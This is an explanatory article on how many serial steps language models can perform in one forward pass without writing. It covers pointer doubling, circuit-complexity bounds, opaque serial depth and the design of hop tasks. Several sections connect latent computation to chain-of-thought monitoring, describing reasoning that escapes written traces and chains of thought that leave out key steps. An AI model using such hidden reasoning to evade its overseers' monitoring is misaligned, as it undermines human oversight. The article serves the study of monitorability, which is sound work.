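# Measuring how much serial computation language models can perform on hidden inputs

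## What serial computation is and where a language model does it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one small piece at a time. Serial computation is work that has to happen in order because each operation, called a serial step, needs the result of an earlier one. Language models can write down intermediate results and read them again later, as a person does when solving a long problem on paper, and current models often write a great deal before they answer. They can also carry out some steps internally, without writing anything. Researchers can measure how many steps a model can do internally if they use problems whose steps they can count.

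### Lookups that have to wait

The following table defines a function f on the ten digits.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The table gives f(3) = 7, f(7) = 2, and f(2) = 9, so f(f(f(3))) = 9. The second lookup has to wait for the first, because the first result, 7, determines which column to read next. Each lookup in a chain like this is called a hop, so finding f(f(f(3))) takes three hops. Longer questions are easy to make from the same table, because the chain that starts at 3 goes through all ten digits before returning to 3.

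Adding ten numbers always takes nine additions, but some of them can be done at the same time. Five people can each add one pair, and the five sums can then be paired and added in the same way. The ten numbers shrink to five, then three, two and one, which takes four rounds. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base a measure on this difference between the number of additions and the number of rounds. They break a computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each and count the operations along the longest path from input to output, so the amount of work done in parallel hardly affects the result. By this count, a sum of n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n, so adding a thousand numbers takes only ten rounds.

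*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of problem "wide" and "deep" and illustrates them with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, whereas the blanks in a hard puzzle depend on one another. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

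Helpers can still speed up the lookups in f, however. A team could spend one round working out f(f(x)) for all ten digits at once, then combine that new table with itself to get four applications of f, and again to get eight. Eight hops would then take three rounds of combining and one final lookup. Each round of combining takes ten lookups, whereas someone following the chain makes one lookup per hop. So a solver may need fewer serial steps than the question has hops. Liu and colleagues similarly caution about their own examples that a problem can be serial in general while particular instances of it have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may need fewer steps than an exact one.

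### One pass through the layers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as a digit. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer in turn computes something from these streams and adds the result to them.

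A layer does this in two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP. Attention takes input from the current token's stream and the streams of all earlier tokens, while the MLP uses only the current token's stream (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). So only attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so higher layers can still use what lower layers contributed. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares this arrangement to a straight-line program, in which each line can use any value set on an earlier line and no line runs twice.

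A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to select the next token.

Suppose the prompt contains the table for f and the question, and the model must reply with a single digit. In an idealised version, attention in some layer finds the entry for 3 and copies the 7 into the stream of the last token. A higher layer then uses the 7 to find the next entry and copy the 2, and a still higher layer uses the 2 to fetch the 9. The model never writes out the 7 or the 2. The lookups must happen in successively higher layers because each layer can use only what the layers below it have supplied. Trained models are less tidy, and one hop may well take several layers.

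Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, never down. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 left in the stream of any earlier token, but nothing layer 20 computes can reach layer 5, either for the same token or for a later one. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. The one-way flow lets the model process all the words of a text at the same time, which, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, made it practical to train very large models on very large amounts of data. It also limits what one pass can compute, and complexity theorists have since made that limit precise.

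A model can bring a result back to the bottom of its stack of layers by writing it down. Once the model has written "7", that token joins the input, and the next pass processes it from the lowest layer up. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can then read back is its chain of thought. With "f(3) = 7" written, the next hop can start from the lowest layer, so a model that writes down every result never needs to fit more than one hop into a pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as a working memory and as the only route by which information can flow from later layers to earlier ones. Any output of more than one token gives the model some use of this route, because generating m tokens takes m forward passes in sequence (*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, 2026). A reply of 32 tokens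 therefore leaves room for some written working even if nobody asked for any.

Computation is latent if it stays in the model's internal activations and does not pass through written text. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this "implicit" reasoning. They formally define it as a model producing a series of intermediate steps and then an answer, with only the answer output as text. A model can also combine latent and written steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model fits two hops into each written step instead of one, a chain of thought of the same length could in principle cover twice as many hops.

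Some newer designs can add serial computation without producing more tokens. A model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Other experimental models feed their final internal state back in as input instead of a token. To calculate the depth of a looped model, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the depth of one loop by the number of loops, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary layers.

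Recurrent depth may already be in use beyond research prototypes. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, cites a press report, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI used it in its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, did not deny this, but replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. If so, Astra still runs a bounded number of layers between one token and the next. But Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

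People measure latent steps mainly because of this dependence on writing. Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, which works best on tasks too long for a model to do without writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on these tasks, the text is an incomplete record and may leave out the part that matters. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that models are becoming much smarter without verbalised reasoning and that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Measurements of latent steps are also relevant to whether a system that uses less compute could predict how a model will interpret an input.

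### Two ways an input can be hidden

In f(f(f(3))), the table and the question are visible, but the input to the second hop, 7, is hidden because a model that answers at once never writes it. The model has to produce the 7 internally, keep it in the residual stream and use it for the second hop.

An input can also be hidden because the text is encoded. Suppose the question gives the starting digit as a word, with each letter moved one place along the alphabet, so that "three" becomes "uisff". The input to the first hop is then hidden, even though all its characters are in the question, because the model must work out which digit they stand for before it can use the table.

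This decoding can mostly be done in parallel. The five letters of "uisff" do not depend on one another, so a model can shift them all back at the same time, much as the five people added their five pairs, and a word twice as long need not take more layers. In an autokey cipher, by contrast, each recovered letter helps to decode a later one, so the decoding is itself a serial chain. Even with the simpler cipher, the model needs successive layers to recover the letters, then the word, and only then do the first lookup.

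Both kinds of hidden input use the same layers for this reason. Suppose a model has *L* layers, decoding takes *a* of them and each hop takes *b*. If the stages run one after another without overlap, the number of hops *k* that fit into one pass must satisfy *a* + *kb* ≤ *L*. For example, a hypothetical model with 40 layers that needs 8 per hop and 10 for decoding can do five hops when the question is in plain text but only three when it is encoded, which is enough for f(f(f(3))) but not for anything longer.

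The model saves no layers by decoding at the coded word, before it reaches the question. If the digit first becomes available in layer 10 of the coded word's stream, later tokens can fetch it only in layer 11 or above. Writing out the decoded word, however, makes all the layers available again for the rest of the computation. The measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose reflects this, because it takes the longest path between one readable token and the next, whatever the computation along that path is for.

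The inequality is only approximate. Some stages can overlap, for instance if a model combines entries of the table in the same layers in which it decodes the starting digit. Decoding may take hardly any layers if the code was common in the training data, and a model may be unable to decode an unfamiliar code however many layers it has. The number of layers a given model needs for a given code has to be measured by experiment.

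### What a model could do, can do and does

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how much serial computation the architecture permits, how much a trained model does when tested, and how much it does unprompted.

A model's layers and the way it is run limit how much serial computation it can perform, whatever its weights. A transformer confined to one pass has a fixed depth, but the same transformer with a chain of thought does not. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish an architecture from a model, which they define as the architecture together with its inference procedure. A high limit is weak evidence of what an actual system can do. Researchers can prove that suitable weights for a task exist, but, as Quanta Magazine notes, this does not mean that training will find them.

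Trained models can perform far below the ceiling. *Physics of Language Models* includes a task about six people. The text gives the birth years of the first three, and for each of the others it names one of the first three who shares their birth year. The model must then give the birth year of one of the others. Every model scored at least 99.1% when asked for a year that the text states directly. When the question required the second hop and the models answered without written working, most were close to guessing, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%.

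A low score may not even show what the trained weights can support. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) gave models chains of assignments such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of the last variable. Thirteen base models, which had not yet been trained further to act as assistants, reliably followed chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The researchers then froze all the weights of one of these models, Qwen3-8B, and trained a small add-on at a single layer, amounting to less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. Accuracy on chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5% to 99%. The number of layers did not change, so the original score cannot have been the architecture's limit. Because the add-on was trained on the task, it is debatable whether the ability was already there or partly new. Either way, it is safer to treat a test result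 as a lower bound on a model's capacity than as a measure of it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud, where a model cannot do the task otherwise, from the propensity to do so, where it tends to write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. A model that can answer f(f(f(3))) in one pass may still write out all three lookups unprompted, or write two and skip one. A test that forbids written working provides evidence about necessity but not propensity. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each.

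Propensity can also change without a change in architecture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training to make chains of thought more informative made models easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. It is uncertain how well those gains would last under continued training, particularly as models get better at answering without written reasoning.

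## Calculating the limit set by the architecture

Complexity theorists study how much a single forward pass can do by translating the transformer into a circuit, a network of very simple operations, and bounding the circuit's depth. Their theorems show that, for any setting of the weights, one pass is a shallow computation however long the prompt is. This does not directly limit the number of hops, because a shallow circuit can sometimes follow a long chain.

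### One pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates, each of which computes one new bit from the bits that reach it. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit's depth as the length of the longest path from any input bit to the output. A circuit's size is its number of gates. A threshold gate accepts any number of inputs and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. This means that as the input grows, the depth stays the same and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

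*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers fits into this class. The proof assumes "log precision", meaning that the model works with numbers of about log n bits for a prompt of n tokens. It replaces the model with gates, one layer at a time.

Much of a layer's work involves only one token or one pair of tokens. A number with c log n bits has only about nᶜ possible values, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete table of answers and look one up in three levels of gates. Attention also has to sum contributions from all n tokens. Adding them in pairs would take about log₂ n rounds, but threshold gates take all n inputs at once and can closely approximate the sum in constant depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal write as d⊕. A layer needs two such sums and three table lookups, so a transformer with d layers becomes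 a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. This depth does not depend on the prompt length n, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Later work tested how much this result depends on its assumptions. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended it to levels of precision far beyond what is usable in practice. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proved a converse using filler tokens, which have no relevant content but give the model more positions to compute in. With enough filler tokens and suitable weights, a constant-depth transformer can simulate any TC⁰ circuit, because the extra positions can act as the circuit's gates. Adding polynomially many filler tokens can't let the model compute anything outside TC⁰, because the padded prompt is just a longer prompt and the first theorem still applies.

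### What written tokens add

A chain of thought removes the limit because each written token starts another pass. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes T tokens can evaluate any circuit with T gates. The model writes the value of one gate per token, in an order that puts each gate after the gates that feed it. When the model reaches gate 57, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, which are already in the text, and the MLP combines them. This method works even if every gate depends on the one before.

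With polynomially many tokens, this covers every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A second paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), showed that a slightly modified transformer with this many tokens solves exactly the problems in P. It cannot go beyond P because an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. The paper also found that a chain of thought that grows only as log n extends what the model can do only slightly, whereas one that grows in proportion to n gives a slightly modified transformer a clear new ability.

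### Which limits rest on unproved conjectures

A single pass provably stays within TC⁰. To show that a model cannot do a task in one pass, someone must also prove that the task lies outside TC⁰, and nobody has proved this for the usual examples. Most of them are in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. NC¹ includes all of TC⁰, and researchers widely believe that it is larger. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is evaluating a logical formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Given enough filler, a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate formulas of every length in one pass if and only if the two classes are equal. The claim that written tokens add power is also conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

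Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ appears to be still open in early December 2026, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn. *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of them separates TC⁰ from NC¹. On 25 November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed the newest lower bounds in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) and did not mention such a separation. The most similar recent result is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI had just proved. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that some polynomials need very large circuits when the circuits build them by adding and multiplying. This does not settle what shallow threshold circuits can do.

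Other results from those months are a reason to keep labelling conditional limits as conditional. Researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, is 2. It turned out to be 9/4. TC⁰ and NC¹ may well be different, but expert consensus is weaker evidence for this than it seemed a year ago.

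### Sixteen hops in four rounds

A solver can keep combining lookup tables, as the team of helpers did with f, so even a proved limit on depth would not limit the number of hops. The table below extends their method to sixteen applications of f.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f once | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| f twice | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
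| f 4 times | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| f 8 times | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| f 16 times | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Each row after the first comes from applying the row above it twice. In the second row, the entry for 3 is 2 and the entry for 2 is 5, so four applications lead from 3 to 5. Repeating this step leads from 3 to 1 after eight applications and to 8 after sixteen, so computing the result of sixteen applications takes four rounds. Computer scientists call this method pointer doubling.

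It also works for numbers that are not powers of two. Thirteen is 1 + 4 + 8, so a solver can use the row for one application to go from 3 to 7, the row for four to go from 7 to 0 and the row for eight to go from 0 to 9. Each of these lookups can happen as soon as its row is ready, so they add little to the number of rounds. (This particular f has another shortcut, because the chain returns to its start after ten hops and sixteen hops therefore end in the same place as six.)

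Transformers are well suited to pointer doubling because every position in the prompt can do a lookup in the same layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show this with a task they call k-hop induction heads. One hop goes from a letter in a string to its most recent earlier occurrence, then to the letter right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" leads to a "b", and a second hop leads to "c". The paper proves that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and one attention head per layer can do k hops, so six layers are enough for 16 hops and eleven for 1,000.

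Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers of two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with k ranging from 0 to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16, so each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops the model could follow. The attention patterns closely resembled the intermediate results in the proof, which is good evidence that the networks had learned a form of doubling.

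Their proof that fewer layers are not enough is conditional on the assumption that a network of computers with limited memory needs about log N rounds of communication to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. A chain of thought lets a shallow model follow many hops, but they prove without any such assumption that a one-layer transformer has to write at least k tokens to do k hops, unless it is extremely wide.

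The hypothetical 40-layer model from earlier could do only five hops because it did them one after another. By Sanford and colleagues' formula, 40 layers are enough for more than 500 billion hops, far more than any prompt could contain.

### Products that resist constant depth

Some tasks have no faster shortcuts. Suppose a prompt lists n rearrangements of five objects, and the model must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them all in order. Each rearrangement in the list is one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, which together form the group A5.

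This would be easy if the order did not matter. To add up a long list of hours on a clock, for example, a model can count how often each number occurs and work out the answer from the counts. Counting is a sum over the prompt, which threshold gates can compute in constant depth. In A5, the counts are not enough, because the order matters. For example, one rearrangement moves objects from position 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and another moves them from 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3. Doing the first and then the second takes the object in position 2 to position 4, but doing them in the opposite order takes it to position 3.

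David Barrington proved in the 1980s that multiplying out such a list is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. Order also matters when rearranging four objects, yet constant-depth threshold circuits can compute those products, so sensitivity to order alone doesn't make a group this hard. A5 is the smallest group for which no such circuits are known.

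A solver still does not have to work through a product in A5 one element at a time. It can combine neighbouring pairs, keep the results in order and repeat, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,000. Sanford and colleagues cite an earlier proof that transformers of logarithmic depth can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A machine that keeps a running product in A5 needs only 60 states, so transformers of logarithmic depth can compute these products, even though the task is hard at constant depth.

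The hardest problems in P might need many more rounds than log n. One is evaluating an arbitrary circuit. Another, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention, is planning a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. The evidence that low-depth circuits can't solve these problems again rests on widely believed conjectures. In experiments, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found that a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations and evaluating circuits, especially for transformers with few layers.

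### Counting the depth of an actual model

Classes such as TC⁰ describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they give no number for a particular model. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed opaque serial depth to supply one. For a network with S parameters that computes a function f_θ, they define the depth as

Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of size polynomial in S of (the longest path in C).

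Each gate in these circuits can either combine two numbers, such as by adding them, multiplying them or taking their maximum, or apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. Because the depth is defined as a minimum, it depends on the function and not on how a programmer wrote it. The limit on size excludes giant lookup tables, which can store the answer to every possible input and would make almost any function look shallow.

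To calculate opaque serial depth, the user marks certain points in the computation as interpretable, normally the input and output tokens. Each marked point is a function of other marked points, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the function is an upper bound on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the network's own computation graph. Their algorithm starts at each marked point, traces every path until it reaches another marked point, and adds up the steps on the longest one. Combining n numbers counts as log₂ n steps, rounded up. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and an activation function. The second takes 4, because it also sums four numbers, and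 the output layer takes 3, for a total of 9.

They did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Bound divided by layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The bound per layer hardly changes, so within this family the measure is nearly proportional to the number of layers. The prompt length matters even less. In the 1B model, 22 layers limit attention to the last 512 tokens and contribute 169 steps each. The other four cover the whole prompt of T tokens and contribute 151 + 2 log₂ T each. With the input and output stages, the total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T. Cutting the prompt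 from the maximum of 32,768 tokens to 1,024 would reduce the total by only 40 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its results are 27% to 29% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways to merge operations. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts run in parallel, so adding more of them increases the number of parameters without making any path much longer. The test model had 91 billion parameters and used 11 billion of them per token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

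This comparison exaggerates the effect of the experts. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for a good part of the gap. The mixture-of-experts model is also narrower and was evaluated on much shorter prompts. The argument is still sound, because a developer can add parameters as experts without adding layers.

The measure differs more between designs when they carry hidden information from one token to the next. In an ordinary transformer with L layers and streams of D numbers, the depth for a text of T tokens grows as L(log T + log D). If the layers pass a hidden state along the text, as recurrent networks do, the depth grows as (L + T) log D, which is linear in the length of the text. A model that feeds its final internal state back in as input multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of times it does so. If a model keeps a memory of uninterpretable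 activations between queries, the measure gives no limit on its depth, because any amount of hidden computation may have gone into each item in the memory.

### A variant based on natural language

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a point, or considering what training optimised that point to do. In a document published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgement with a fixed rule. They count a point as a bottleneck only if it outputs tokens that got their meanings when the model learned to imitate text or other human-readable material. Later training must not add new kinds of output, turn the tokens into a code for some other type of data,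 or adjust them as continuous values for use in later passes. Redwood calls this measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

The two definitions give different results in some cases. In one experimental technique, the model passes on a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still treat these mixtures as interpretable, since they are made from ordinary tokens. Under Redwood's rule they are opaque, so every step of such reasoning adds to the depth. The difference can reverse when reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unreadable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough of this training could make the text less interpretable, which would be a reason to stop counting it as a bottleneck. Redwood still counts it, so that a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it. As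 a result, a low NLS depth does not guarantee a readable chain of thought.

The circuits differ as well. Redwood allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and sets a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates instead of a polynomial one. A single gate can then multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and apply the activation function, which takes three steps under the other definition. With this and some other savings, Redwood arrives at 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, compared with 4,490. For a standard transformer, it gives the approximation

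layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ prompt length⌉ + 17),

which comes to 1,976 for the same model.

Redwood acknowledges a flaw in its measure, which counts every step on a path equally, even steps that contribute nothing to the model's thinking. The flaw became clear with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose 61 layers each run a long series of normalisations twice on just 16 numbers. Each series adds 100 steps to the model's depth, for a total of 12,200. These normalisations use no learned parameters and can do almost no reasoning. When Redwood ignored them, the longest remaining path was only 25% shorter.

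### How much the bounds exclude

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued that bounds of this size offer little protection. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him describing how he asked experts on circuit complexity about the argument that a model is safe if it runs only a low-depth circuit between tokens. They agreed that a bound on depth helps significantly only if it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". The post takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already perform more than a hundred serial operations per token.

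Multiplying a million elements of A5 in pairs takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, rounds, because each round halves the list. A model with several dozen layers might be able to do this in one pass. The theorem that constant depth is not enough for A5 applies to lists of unlimited length. At the lengths people use, a fixed number of layers may rule out very little.

Thresholds stated as a number of operations are also ambiguous, because what counts as one operation varies. The same post cites a proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger that a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden path is longer than 100,000 serial operations. Roger put a forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, which would allow 250 passes between readable tokens. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so Redwood's approximation gives it a depth of roughly 8,000 operations. The same threshold would then allow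 only 12 passes.

Comparisons that use one definition throughout are more informative. According to Redwood Research, no open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, whereas a model that performed 1,000 steps of reasoning in its hidden states would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. A measure that is off by a factor of two or three can still detect a change that large. Irving's objection applies instead to using the number as evidence that a model with today's depth cannot do a dangerous piece of reasoning without writing it down.

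The bounds also don't account for training. The small networks that Sanford and colleagues studied learned to double, but they were trained almost entirely on hops, and Sanford and colleagues say that how transformers learn such solutions is an open theoretical question. Models trained on general text seem to use their layers much less efficiently. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, but it got most 24-line chains of assignments wrong until Jin and colleagues trained their add-on. If doubling works for that task as it does for k-hop induction heads, about six layers would be enough.

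## Choosing a task whose number of steps is known

The architectural limits are so loose that only a test can show how many steps a trained model takes in one pass. The tester gives the model longer and longer problems, has it answer without writing anything first, and looks for the length at which accuracy falls. But if a problem labelled "six steps" can be solved in two, a correct answer is not evidence that the model took six, so most of the work goes into choosing the task.

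### A known minimum number of steps

Ordinary benchmarks don't come with a step count, so researchers estimate one. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* used the number of equations for MATH, a set of competition problems, and the number of calculator steps for GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Without written working, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 45.5% of the MATH problems with a count of one and 15.4% of those with a count of seven or more. With a chain of thought, it solved 82% to 88% at every count. Many problems with a count of one probably take several steps, since the model failed more than half of them without written working but solved most of them with it. The decline is therefore weaker evidence for an effect of depth than it appears. Time horizons rate tasks by how long they take a person, not by how many serial steps they require.

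With an artificial task, such as repeatedly applying the digit table f, the tester chooses the number of hops. That number is how many steps it takes to apply f one hop at a time, but pointer doubling can take fewer serial steps.

To call it a minimum, someone has to prove that no faster method works. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, put this in terms of the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. For inputs x of length n with correct answers y(x), they define

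ceiling(n) = max over circuits C of fixed depth and polynomial size of P[C(x) = y(x)].

A task is serial on average if this ceiling stays below 1 for long inputs, and maximally serial if the ceiling is no higher than guessing. Computing products in the group A5 is maximally serial, assuming a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. This result applies to inputs that are long relative to the model. An eight-layer transformer in the same study correctly computed 88.6% of products of 64 elements without a chain of thought. No theorem guarantees the step count at the lengths used in most tests, so the tester has to look for shortcuts one by one.

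### No shallow shortcut

The chain in f returns to its start after ten hops, so nine hops forward end in the same place as one hop back. For example, nine hops from 3 lead to 6, the digit whose entry in f is 3. A model that used this shortcut would do badly at seven hops and well at nine. Accuracy that recovers as the chain gets longer is a sign that some lengths have a shortcut.

Another sign that a task has a shallow solution is accuracy that never falls as the lists get longer. He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply out lists of elements from three groups. Each group has 60 elements, so a blind guess is right 1/60 of the time. One group, Z60, works like a clock with 60 positions, so the product depends only on how often each element appears in the list. On lists of 128 elements, the models without a chain of thought got every Z60 product right but scored only 1/60 on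 A5. They scored 1/4 on the third group, A4 × Z5, because counting narrows the answer to four elements and the models guessed among those. A shallow method also exists for finding the right one of the four, but the models did not learn it in training.

A task may have a shortcut that no model uses. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested language models on nested function calls in which each function calls another and adds a constant. A chain of three calls might come to 4 + 2 + 3 + 1, and a model could add these numbers in any order. Accuracy fell from 88–100% at one call to at most 15% at eight, so these models had no reliable way of adding all the numbers at once. But if a later model scored 90% at eight calls, nobody could tell from the score whether it had followed the chain or summed the constants. Operations whose order matters would make it possible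 to tell, as long as the wrong order also gives a wrong answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that treat arithmetic operations as interchangeable even when they are not.

The problem generator can also leak the answer. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, gave small models a list of links of the form "A is B" and asked which of two candidates was reachable from a starting point. They tried to remove superficial cues, but their generator, adapted from an older benchmark, still tended to give the correct candidate fewer incoming links than the wrong one. Models that answered directly or after filler tokens did well on problems with three to six hops, the lengths they had trained on, and poorly on problems with seven to twelve.

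Cheng and Zhang exposed the cue with matched pairs of problems. The two problems in each pair had the same path and the same answer, but one or two irrelevant links pointed to the correct candidate in one and to the wrong candidate in the other. This difference strongly affected those models' accuracy, which it should not have done if they were searching the graph. Without the pairs and the longer problems, a tester might have concluded that the models were performing a six-hop search.

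Symmetry prevents this kind of leak. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length run outward from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of links and a target node at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch. The branches look alike locally, so counting links does not help. The researchers left out branches of two nodes because the answer would be the node listed next to the target.

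### Fresh random content

A model that remembers an answer does not need to take any steps to work it out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used selection from MATH, and the model reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time. Given 80% of the text, it answered correctly 63.8% of the time. Correct answers to incomplete questions are strong evidence of memorisation. Using a new random table for every question prevents the model from recalling the answer.

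A test that chains remembered facts can't use random content, because the model must already know the facts. It may also know the answer to the whole chain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can skip working out the year if her name and "United States" often appeared together in its training data. For 85% of the questions in an older set about celebrities, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus. For their own dataset, SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of six such corpora. Models scored about three times as high on a comparable set without these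 controls.

### A known guessing baseline

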